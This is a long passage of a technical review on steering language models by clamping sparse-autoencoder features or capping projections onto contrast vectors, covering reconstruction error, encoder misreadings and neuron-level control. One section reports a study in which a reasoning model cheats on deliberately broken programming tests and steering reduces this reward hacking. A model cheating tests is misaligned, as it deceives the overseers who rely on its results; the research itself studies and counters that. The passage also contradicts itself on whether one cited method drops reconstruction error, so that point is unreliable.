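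Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations of up to 15 turns kept models in character. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of much longer sessions with coding agents, tested 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them. A single reminder in the prompt, which is much easier than editing activations, largely restored the assistant's usual way of speaking. However, the reminder did no better than a placebo text with the same structure at getting models to follow formatting rules.

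The Assistant Axis also may not be the only assistant direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of assistant and role-play features in sparse autoencoders, builds a similar contrast vector but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single assistant direction.

### Is the threshold worth having?

Lu and colleagues argue for capping partly because it acts only when needed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared capping directly with additive steering for a different behaviour, reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model that reasons before answering, programming tasks with deliberately broken tests that it could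 pass only by cheating. They also gave it the original tasks to check that it could still program.

Their main direction was a contrast vector between reasoning in which the model cheats and reasoning in which it declines to. They used a ceiling to limit activation along this direction. They also made a direction from passages where the model cited a set of written principles against cheating, and used a floor to raise activation along it. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they intervened at only one layer.

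| Intervention | Cheated on broken tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cheating direction, ceiling at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cheating direction, ceiling at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cheating direction, ceiling at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Cheating direction, additive steering, −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Cheating direction, additive steering, −6 | 0% | 77% |
| Principles direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 73% |
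| Principles direction, additive steering, +8 | 3% | 72% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

The ceiling worked, so capping can be useful outside the Assistant Axis, and one layer is sometimes enough. But additive steering did about as well as the ceiling, and the floor did worse than adding the same direction. Putting the principles in the prompt also nearly eliminated cheating, although Meek and colleagues argue that a prompt is easier for a hostile user to override and may lose its effect in long sessions.

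Each figure comes from only 60 runs, and the 90% confidence intervals for the share of original tasks solved are nearly 20 percentage points wide. The runs could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method in preserving the model's programming ability.

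## Are the two operations the same once they are written out?

Clamping a feature and clamping a direction push an activation along the same line if they use the same direction, but usually by different amounts, because they measure the current value differently. Templeton and colleagues measured a feature's current value with the SAE's encoder, which usually gives a different number from the activation's projection onto the direction. Researchers sometimes treat the two operations as one. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Templeton and colleagues for a "clamping intervention" that subtracts an activation's projection onto a direction and then adds a chosen amount of a direction back.

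### Deriving the formulas

An SAE splits an activation x into a constant, a sum of features and the reconstruction error:

x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e

To clamp feature j at a value c and keep the error, the code replaces f_j with c and leaves every other term alone. The total changes by (c − f_j) times d_j, so:

x′ = x + (c − f_j(x)) d_j

The constant, the other features and the error all cancel. Even if the dictionary has 34 million features, the clamp needs only two vectors from it, the one that measures feature j and the one that writes it. (Some SAEs keep only the few largest activations on each token. With those, the code has to compute the other features too, to find out whether feature j is among the largest.)

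The formula assumes that d_j has length one. The decoder vectors in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs vary in length, but the researchers scale each vector to length one and multiply the feature's activation by the original length, so the formula still holds.

For the direction clamp, the current value is the projection ⟨x, v⟩ onto a direction v. To bring it to a value τ, the code adds the shortfall:

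x′ = x + (τ − ⟨x, v⟩) v

Each formula moves the activation along one direction by the target minus the current reading. A floor or ceiling does this only when the reading is out of bounds. The operations differ in how they get the reading and the direction. The direction clamp uses v for both, while the feature clamp takes the reading with the encoder and moves the activation along the feature's decoder vector.

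### What happens to other directions

Suppose a clamp moves the activation by an amount m along a direction d. The projection onto any other unit direction u then changes by:

⟨x′, u⟩ − ⟨x, u⟩ = m ⟨d, u⟩

This is the size of the move times the overlap between the two directions. If they are at right angles, the overlap is zero and u is unaffected.

Spillover onto other directions can help steering as well as harm it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) measured how hard they had to push various SAE features to make a model refuse ten percentage points more often. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a smaller push. The correlation was strongest in Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55, and much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours, some of which favour refusal too. They left off-target effects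 for later work.

The overlap rule doesn't depend on how anyone calculated m or found d. So if a feature clamp and a direction clamp make the same move along the same direction, the later layers receive identical activations and the model behaves identically. If the feature clamp keeps the reconstruction error, any difference in side effects must come from the direction or the size of the move.

### A worked example

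Take an SAE with two features in three dimensions, and let b be zero:

- Feature 1 has direction d1 = (1, 0, 0) and activation 1.
- Feature 2 has direction d2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 2.
- The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.5).

The activation is the sum of these contributions, (1, 0, 0) + (1.2, 1.6, 0) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (2.2, 1.6, 0.5). Its projection onto d1 is 2.2, although feature 1 has an activation of only 1. The other 1.2 comes from feature 2, whose direction has a dot product of 0.6 with d1.

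The table compares clamping feature 1 with clamping the projection onto d1. It also gives the projection onto d2 after each clamp. That projection was 2.6 before clamping.

| Rule | Clamping feature 1 | Projection onto d2 | Clamping the projection onto d1 | Projection onto d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 2.0 | (0, 1.6, 0.5) | 1.28 |
| Set to 5 | (6.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 5.0 | (5, 1.6, 0.5) | 4.28 |
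| Floor at 2 | (3.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 3.2 | (2.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 2.6 |

Setting feature 1 to 0 subtracts one unit of d1, which is exactly what feature 1 contributed. Setting the projection onto d1 to 0 subtracts 2.2 units of d1, including the 1.2 that came from feature 2. The direction clamp therefore also removes part of feature 2, and the projection onto d2 falls to 1.28, compared with 2.0 under the feature clamp.

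When the target is 5, the feature clamp is more disruptive. It moves the activation by 4 because the feature starts at 1, while the direction clamp moves it by 2.8 because the projection starts at 2.2. A floor of 2 changes the activation if it applies to the feature, but not if it applies to the projection, which is already above 2.

Which clamp removes feature 1 more accurately depends on how the later layers use the activation. After the feature clamp, the projection onto d1 is still 1.2, so a later layer that responds to this projection will behave as if some of feature 1 were still there. If the later layer corrects for the overlap with feature 2, the direction clamp removes too much, because its result, (0, 1.6, 0.5), is what the activation would be with feature 1 at −1.2. We can't tell from the algebra which of these cases describes a real model.

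For a fixed clamp with the same target, the two results in the example always differ by 1.2 units of d1. In general, the difference is:

⟨x, d_j⟩ − f_j = ⟨b, d_j⟩ + Σ f_i ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ + ⟨e, d_j⟩

where the sum covers every feature except j. If this number were the same on every token, someone could add it to the target of the direction clamp and get the same result as the feature clamp. But it depends on which other features are active. If feature 2 were silent, the difference in the example would be zero. No single target makes the two clamps agree on all tokens.

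### What the encoder does, and what happens when it misses

The encoder can separate the two features because it measures feature 1 along a different vector from d1. In the example, w = (1, −0.75, 0) would work. Its dot product is 1 with d1 and 0 with d2, so its dot product with the whole activation is 1, the correct value for feature 1. The −0.75 cancels what feature 2 would otherwise add to the reading.

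Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder vector as a feature's direction because the decoder represents the feature, whereas the encoder detects it. To detect a feature well, the encoder has to cancel out other signals that could be mistaken for the feature, so its weights also reflect those signals.

When there are far more features than dimensions, one vector can't cancel all the interference from other features, so the encoder also sets low scores to zero. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, each feature has a learned threshold below which its score becomes zero. This removes false readings but can also hide a feature that is weakly present.

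Suppose the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for feature 1 in the example. The SAE then reconstructs only (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the missing unit of d1 becomes part of the error, which is now (1, 0, 0.5). Setting the feature to 0 has no effect because it is already 0. The result is still (2.2, 1.6, 0.5), and the unit of d1 that the clamp was meant to remove remains in the error. Setting the feature to 5 adds five units instead of four and gives (7.2, 1.6, 0.5). The direction clamp gives the same results as before because it doesn't use the encoder.

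The formula suggests that misses matter most when suppressing a trait. A miss makes the clamp fail completely on that token if the clamp is setting the feature to zero, but changes the size of the push by at most a tenth if the clamp is raising the feature to ten times its maximum.

It is hard to know how often encoders miss a concept that is present. Templeton and colleagues found it more difficult to measure how reliably a feature responds to its concept than to check whether its strong activations fit its name. They did a basic check with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active on average in each. That is reassuring for a famous landmark, but it is little evidence about flattery or secrecy, where it is harder to decide which sentences should count.

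### Features are usually silent, but projections never are

Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as a feature's default state. The figures for their largest SAE imply that the average feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. About 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but excluding them raises the average only to about one token in 40,000. Features for common traits may well be active more often than this.

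On a token where the feature is inactive, f_j is 0 and a fixed clamp adds c times d_j, just as additive steering does. Even where the feature is active, a strong clamp differs little from addition. A clamp at 10× the feature's maximum adds ten times that maximum when the feature is inactive and nine times when it is at its peak. The clamp that made Claude 3 Sonnet call itself a bridge was therefore within about 10% of additive steering, at least on text where the feature stayed within its usual range. This is an inference from the formula, and Templeton and colleagues didn't report comparing the two.

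*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a simplified version of Anthropic's method. This version multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the feature's maximum activation and a chosen strength, stores the result, and adds it to the residual stream, so the SAE doesn't have to run during generation.

The shortcut is less accurate for gentler clamps. At about twice the feature's maximum, the strength that worked best for the Eiffel Tower, a fixed clamp adds only half as much on tokens where the feature is at its maximum as on tokens where it is inactive. Tokens with high activation also become more common when the clamp works. The clamp doesn't directly affect the layers below it, but they process the text the model has already written, which is now about the tower. This fits Louapre's explanation of why clamping did better than addition.

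A floor on a feature is also close to constant addition, because any floor above zero raises the feature to that value on every token where it is inactive. A ceiling acts only on the rare tokens where the feature exceeds the threshold. Because the encoder never outputs a negative value, a floor at zero does nothing, and a ceiling at zero has the same effect as setting the feature to zero. So although the code for raising and removing a feature is the same, raising it changes nearly every token, while removing it changes very few.

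*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) avoids this by setting a feature to the chosen value only where its activation is already above zero. The aim is unlearning, or making a model behave as though it lacked certain knowledge. A conditional clamp can use a strong setting without affecting text on other subjects, as long as the feature is inactive there. But it can't introduce a trait that the model isn't already showing.

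A projection is almost never exactly zero, and its usual values may be far from zero, so one can set a floor just below the normal range. If the projections on four tokens are 14, 9, 12 and 6, a floor at 8 changes only the last, raising it to 8. Meek and colleagues argue that this selectivity is valuable because any edit may have unwanted effects, so editing fewer tokens should cause fewer such effects over a long session.

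Whether a floor really leaves ordinary tokens alone depends on the threshold, as Yoo and colleagues' results for languages other than English show.

### Does the clamped quantity end up at the target?

A clamped projection always does. Taking the dot product of the new activation with v gives:

⟨x′, v⟩ = ⟨x, v⟩ + (τ − ⟨x, v⟩) ⟨v, v⟩ = τ

The last step works because v has length one, so ⟨v, v⟩ = 1. The guarantee covers only the layer with the clamp.

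A clamped feature may not end up at c if the new activation goes back through the encoder. The feature's score, before any threshold, changes by the size of the move times w_j · d_j, and this dot product need not equal 1. Suppose it is 0.8 and the feature was active at 1. Clamping the feature to 5 moves the activation by 4, which raises the score by 3.2, so the encoder outputs 4.2. If the feature was instead inactive with a score of −2, the clamp moves the activation by 5, which raises the score by 4, so the encoder outputs 2.

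The model doesn't use the encoder, so this mismatch doesn't directly affect what it writes. It does matter to anyone using the SAE to check whether a clamp has worked. It also means "feature at 5" describes how much of the decoder direction the code has put into the reconstruction, rather than a state for which the encoder would output 5.

A feature may also detect a concept well but be of little use for making the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well they matched the input text and how well they influenced the output. Most features did well on only one of these measures. Contrast vectors may have a similar mismatch between detecting a concept and producing it.

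### Three separate choices

Golden Gate Claude and activation capping differ in where the direction comes from, in the rule for changing the activation along it, and in whether there is a reconstruction error to keep or drop. Researchers can make these choices separately, and other projects have combined them in different ways.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) takes its direction from an SAE but uses a dot product and a threshold to decide when to apply it. To build the direction, it compares average feature activations on text that shows a behaviour and on neutral text, then combines the decoder vectors of the features that differ most. Using a few well-chosen features is meant to bring in fewer unrelated attributes than an ordinary contrast vector would. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also used a dot product with their contrast vectors, but only to detect concepts. When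 steering, they added the vector regardless of the dot product's value.

The rule has variants besides a floor, a ceiling and a fixed clamp. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes one that uses separate numbers for the boundary and the target. With a boundary of 2 and a target of 4, a token at 1.9 moves to 4, while a token at 2.1 stays where it is. Another variant reflects a token across the boundary, so 1.9 becomes 2.1 and 0 becomes 4. A floor would raise both 1.9 and 0 to 2.

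The remaining choice arises only when the SAE's output goes back into the model. The method that *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes drops the error, so the formula becomes:

x′ = x − e + (c − f_j(x)) d_j

The extra −e term doesn't depend on the strength of the clamp. In the worked example, setting feature 1 to 0 now gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the third coordinate would be 0 even if the clamp left feature 1 at its original value. How much this harms a real model depends on what the error contains.

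| Method | Source of the direction | Rule | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | One SAE feature | Fixed clamp | Kept |
| *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* | One SAE feature | Fixed clamp | Dropped |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | One SAE feature | Addition | Not involved |
| *Right Token, Right Time* | Several SAE features | Acts only past a dot-product threshold | Not involved |
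| Wu and colleagues, contrast vectors | Contrast vector | Addition | Not involved |
| Lu and colleagues | Contrast vector | Floor | Not involved |

If the public Golden Gate Claude used the published procedure, dropping the autoencoder's reconstruction error can't explain its odd behaviour. The more likely cause is a very large change to the activations at every token, and a change that large along a contrast vector could cause similar behaviour.

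Golden Gate Claude and the capped models also differ in clamping strength and in the number of layers clamped, so comparing them can't show whether SAE features or contrast vectors make better controls. A fairer test would measure the residual stream's projection onto a trait feature's decoder direction, then apply the same kind of floor at the same layers as for a contrast vector. A second test could isolate the encoder's effect by clamping along one decoder direction in two runs, one using the encoder's reading and the other using the projection, with targets chosen to make the same average change to the residual stream. Neither test would require inserting an SAE's reconstruction into the model.

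## When does reconstruction error leak into behaviour?

Reconstruction error affects behaviour directly only when the code replaces the residual-stream activation with the SAE's output. If the code adds the error back, the error cancels. If it doesn't, the error is missing from the activation at every token, even when no feature is edited. However, if part of a trait lies in the error, adding the error back leaves that part unchanged when the trait's feature is clamped.

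### Who keeps the error?

Templeton and colleagues keep the reconstruction error, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. Contrary to what was stated earlier, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* also keeps the error and passes it to the next layer with the edited reconstruction. The model in that experiment still lost a good deal of benchmark accuracy, which a dropped error can't explain. Methods that only add a decoder direction have no error to drop.

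Researchers drop the error when they test how good an SAE is. They replace each activation with its reconstruction, without editing any features, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This shows how much damage a clamp that drops the error would do before changing any feature.

Running the model with the SAE attached and no feature edited shows whether the steering software keeps the reconstruction error. If it does, the output will match the original model's, apart from rounding. If the output changes by more than that, the software is dropping the error, and this unedited run is the right baseline for measuring the clamp's effect.

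### How large is the error?

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared distance, this figure understates the length of the error, which can be about 59% (the square root of 0.35) of the activation's typical distance from the average activation. The push that worked best for Louapre's Eiffel Tower Llama was half the typical length of an activation. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different models and the first is measured from the average activation while the second is measured from zero. Still, dropping an error that large is a sizeable intervention.

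The usual measure of how reconstruction error affects the model's predictions is next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With one openly released set of SAEs for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, the loss rose from about 3.3 to a little under 3.6 at worst. A rise of 0.3 means the model typically gives the correct token about 26% less probability. One reader estimated this to be roughly the gap between a model with 410 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion.

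Researchers often report "loss recovered", which can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model running on reconstructions has a loss of 3, and the model with that layer's activations wiped out has a loss of 13. The reconstruction recovers 10 of the 11 units, or 91%, but the correct token gets only about 37% of the probability it had in the original model.

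Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The share of unexplained variance is roughly the same at all three, but loss consistently rises more for the residual stream. This makes sense because an SAE on the MLP output replaces one layer's contribution, whereas an SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far. This is a drawback for persona control, since Templeton and colleagues clamped their features in the residual stream.

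In Gemma Scope 2, larger dictionaries and more active features per token both reduce reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained some of their SAEs further, penalising changes to the model's predictions as well as errors in reconstructing the activation. They say it is still an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

Some of the error may come from an avoidable problem with how SAEs handle extreme activations. On a few tokens, transformers produce enormous activations, mostly along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied SAEs that allow 64 active features per token. In three of the models, an SAE used about 63 of the 64 for that direction on those tokens, leaving almost none for the content of the text. The proposed fix is to subtract the projection onto that direction and train the SAE on what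 remains. This improved reconstruction of the remaining content, and in GPT-2 about 84% of the improvement was on ordinary tokens. The repaired SAE is a hybrid that handles one direction with a plain projection and the rest with features.

### Is the error worse than random noise?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with their sparse-autoencoder reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. The ratio stayed above two when Gurnee changed only a single token, so the gap was not only due to errors compounding across tokens. The results varied a lot from token to token. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point did, and some changed them far more.

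The random points were a lenient comparison because real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same average and spread as real ones, then moved the original activation the same distance along the difference between each pair. They confirmed Gurnee's result for completely random directions, but the gap mostly closed against the new baseline. It nearly vanished at layer 6, though results at other layers varied considerably.

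An earlier baseline, intended to be fairer, moved each activation towards another random activation. Lee and Heimersheim point out that this partly subtracts the original activation, which is disruptive in itself, so the baseline overstated the damage a typical change does.

Their reply helps explain the reconstruction error but doesn't make it less harmful. The error does about as much damage as a typical change of the same size between real activations, so it must contain information that the later layers use. For anyone clamping features, the absolute size of the damage matters more than whether it exceeds a random baseline.

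The damage also grows unevenly with the size of the error. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations gradually along the error direction, the predictions barely changed at first and then changed roughly in proportion to the distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations are surrounded by plateaus where small changes have little effect, but artificial activations assembled from SAE features are not. Because a reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, it may have lost some of the original activation's tolerance for small changes, and a clamp would then do more damage when applied to the reconstruction than to the original. That is a guess, since the experiment used artificial combinations of features and no clamps.

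### What does the error contain?

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible reasons why models do worse when they run on reconstructions. Researchers may not yet be good at training SAEs, or they may need to allow more active features. Or activations may contain a dense signal, spread across most tokens, that a sparse dictionary systematically misses.

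There is some evidence for the dense signal. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict the error from the activation. Across models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. It would have failed if the errors were random noise. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, at 70% to 95%. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

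Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, are mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces, meaning whole groups of directions. Shrinkage would also make the error easy for a linear map to predict, because the error would point along the activation, and the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a value close to 1.

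The part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict, however, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token was held fixed. Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best combination of features for each token. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. If the pattern continues, a bigger dictionary will never remove the whole error.

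When Engels and colleagues added only the predictable part of the error back to the reconstruction, or only the unpredictable part, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored. So someone who drops the error can't assume that the unpredictable part is unimportant.

### The part of a trait that a feature clamp misses

Keeping the error protects everything in it, including any part of the trait that someone is trying to change. The algebra makes this easier to see. Take a contrast vector between flattering text and plain text. The SAE's constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves two parts:

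contrast vector = Σ (f̄_i,flattering − f̄_i,plain) d_i + (ē_flattering − ē_plain)

The bars stand for averages. The sum is the part of the difference that the SAE's features capture, and the last term is the part left in the error.

Take the two features from the earlier three-dimensional example, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose feature 1 stands for flattery and feature 2 for long answers, and that they have these averages:

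| | Feature 1 (flattery) | Feature 2 (length) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering text | 3 | 2 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Plain text | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, −0.5) |

The contrast vector is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2.6, 0.8, 1). A clamp on feature 1 moves the activation only along the first coordinate, so it leaves the flattery in the third coordinate unchanged. The contrast vector includes that flattery, but it also includes one unit of answer length, because the flattering examples happened to be longer.

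The SAE feature misses some of the flattery, and the contrast vector includes an irrelevant length component. Better-matched examples would remove the length component, but getting the missing flattery into a feature would require a better SAE. The contrast vector can also miss some of the flattery because it averages differences across examples. If flattery shifts the reconstruction error one way in some sentences and the opposite way in others, the shifts cancel.

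Unlike the one in the toy example, a real dictionary usually has enough directions to cover the whole space, so some combination of features could reach the missing part. But the encoder didn't use those features to describe the missing part, so the SAE's output doesn't show which ones to clamp.

As with a feature that the encoder misses, the part of a trait that the reconstruction misses probably matters most when suppressing the trait, because setting the feature to zero leaves that part in the residual stream unless the clamp also drops the error. Dropping the error removes everything else in it too, so such a clamp might look better at suppressing flattery simply because it does more damage. This is another reason to compare it with a run that uses reconstructions without any clamping.

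The experiments on reconstruction error don't show how much of any persona trait the error contains. Engels and colleagues measured errors on general text, and the predictable component of those errors could be mostly information about grammar, formatting or position in the document.

### Why SAEs misread contrast vectors

Ideally, one could run a contrast vector through an SAE, see which features it contains, delete the irrelevant ones, such as answer length, and clamp the rest. Researchers have tried this with mixed results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) describe earlier attempts in which the reconstructed vectors often no longer steered the model. In one case, the reconstructed vectors did much worse at tasks such as translating English into Spanish, and the researchers blamed reconstruction error. Mayne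 and colleagues identify two other causes.

The main test case was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. The experiment built a contrast vector from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, then ran the vector through a Gemma Scope SAE.

The first problem is that a contrast vector doesn't look like an activation. An encoder learns the constant in each feature's score from full-sized activations. The corrigibility vector was much shorter than any normal activation, so its dot products were small and the constants determined most of the result. To demonstrate this, Mayne and colleagues also ran a vector of zeros through the SAE. A correct description of zero would have no active features, but the SAE gave nearly the same answer for both vectors:

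| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Anyone who took feature 4888 for the corrigibility feature would have been reading the encoder's constant.

Scaling the contrast vector up to a normal length doesn't fix this. Activations contain a default component that is present whatever the text, and the encoder's constants offset it. Suppose the default component contributes −80 to a feature's score and the constant is +80, so the feature normally sits at zero. The activations from both sets of prompts contain the default component, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The encoder still adds its 80, so the feature appears to be strongly active, and scaling the vector doesn't restore the missing −80.

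The second problem is that feature activations can't be negative. If a feature is more active on the plain text than on the flattering text, the contrast vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the SAE gives it a value of zero, which makes it look irrelevant. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the features that were active on either set of prompts were more active on the prompts without the trait.

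Sometimes a negative amount of one feature appears as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts, so the contrast vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was hardly ever active on either set of prompts, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Moving one unit away from 14004 therefore also moves 0.82 units towards 3517. The SAE gave 3517 a positive activation, and someone relying on that output would have clamped a feature that has little to do with corrigibility.

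Mayne and colleagues suggest running the two sets of prompts through the SAE separately and subtracting the feature activations afterwards. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the differences can be negative. *Right Token, Right Time* computes its direction in much the same way, from differences in average feature activation. The result corresponds to the sum in the formula above, so it still omits the difference between the two average errors. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that using the SAE twice for each pair gives its error more chances to affect the result, and they left testing to later work.

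These findings show that the encoder is unsuitable for interpreting a difference between activations. They don't show that contrast vectors are uninterpretable or that SAE features are poor controls. Claims that a contrast vector contains many irrelevant features need the same caution, because some of those features may come from the encoder's constants.

### Could individual neurons avoid the problem?

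An MLP has its own internal units, called neurons, and they need no reconstruction. Each neuron k has an activation a_k and a fixed output vector u_k, and the MLP adds the following to the residual stream:

MLP output = constant + Σ a_k u_k

This sum is exact because it is how the model computes the output. Clamping a neuron to c changes the residual stream by (c − a_k) u_k, which has the same form as a feature clamp. There is no reconstruction error to keep or drop, and no encoder that might miss the neuron's activity.

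Many researchers stopped analysing individual neurons because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata had helped find the image-model circuit behind the original case for superposition, in which a network seemed to store a car concept across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

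Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

Neurons also seem less like mixtures of unrelated concepts when one looks at their output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or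 fewer of the cases they sampled.

For clamping, what matters most is whether neurons make good controls. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons' output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Choosing the neurons required no extra training or labelled examples. The approach treats a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in particular contexts.

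Neurons have their own version of the missing-trait problem. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, and a disposition such as flattery probably involves at least as many. Clamping one neuron leaves in place everything that the other neurons and attention add to the residual stream.

The advantage of an exact sum also disappears if someone keeps only the neurons that seem important. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. That increase is small for such a large cut, but it is the same kind of error as an SAE's. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9%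 to 21.5% within the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Finding the neurons behind a trait may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

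## What else changes when one feature or direction is held fixed?

Clamping a feature can do serious damage even when reconstruction error causes almost none of it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail, identified the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, and clamped each one upwards. Clamping feature 22373 raised refusals the most.

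| | No clamp | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, but the benchmark losses are odd because the researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C disproportionately often. Its score on high-school world history fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its college mathematics score fell only five points, but it started at 35%, already near chance.

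Running the model on the SAE's reconstructions with no clamp lowered its MMLU score by only about two points and slightly improved GSM8K, so reconstruction error doesn't explain the harm from clamping the refusal feature. The harm also isn't specific to refusal, since clamping a philosophy feature did similar or greater harm. With the philosophy feature clamped, the model responded to a request for the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles' email address by crediting the characters to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing".

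### Pushes of unnatural size

Some of the damage comes from the size of the push. Suppose the code adds a vector that is r times as long as the activation and at a right angle to it. Then:

new length ÷ old length = √(1 + r²)

cosine between new and old = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long (r = 1), the activation becomes 41% longer and turns by 45 degrees. The next layer's rescaling then reduces everything the model had already computed to 71% of its usual strength, even if the pushed direction overlaps with nothing else.

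Damage to the model's other abilities grows unevenly as the clamp is raised. Clamping two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to only 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the clamp on a refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 reduced GSM8K from 61% to 7% and MMLU from 59% to 53%. Mathematics may suffer more because the model has to write out several steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. If so, multiple-choice tests will understate the damage to ordinary writing.

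Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured changes in both the activation and the text. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and chose three features, which they labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer (as in "I don't have feelings") and wonder at the cosmos. They added multiples of the features' decoder directions, one at a time and all together, and compared the results with random directions. Three of the test prompts asked about the model's interests, and the other three were unrelated to philosophy: a recipe for tomato soup, how a car engine works, and how to change a flat tyre.

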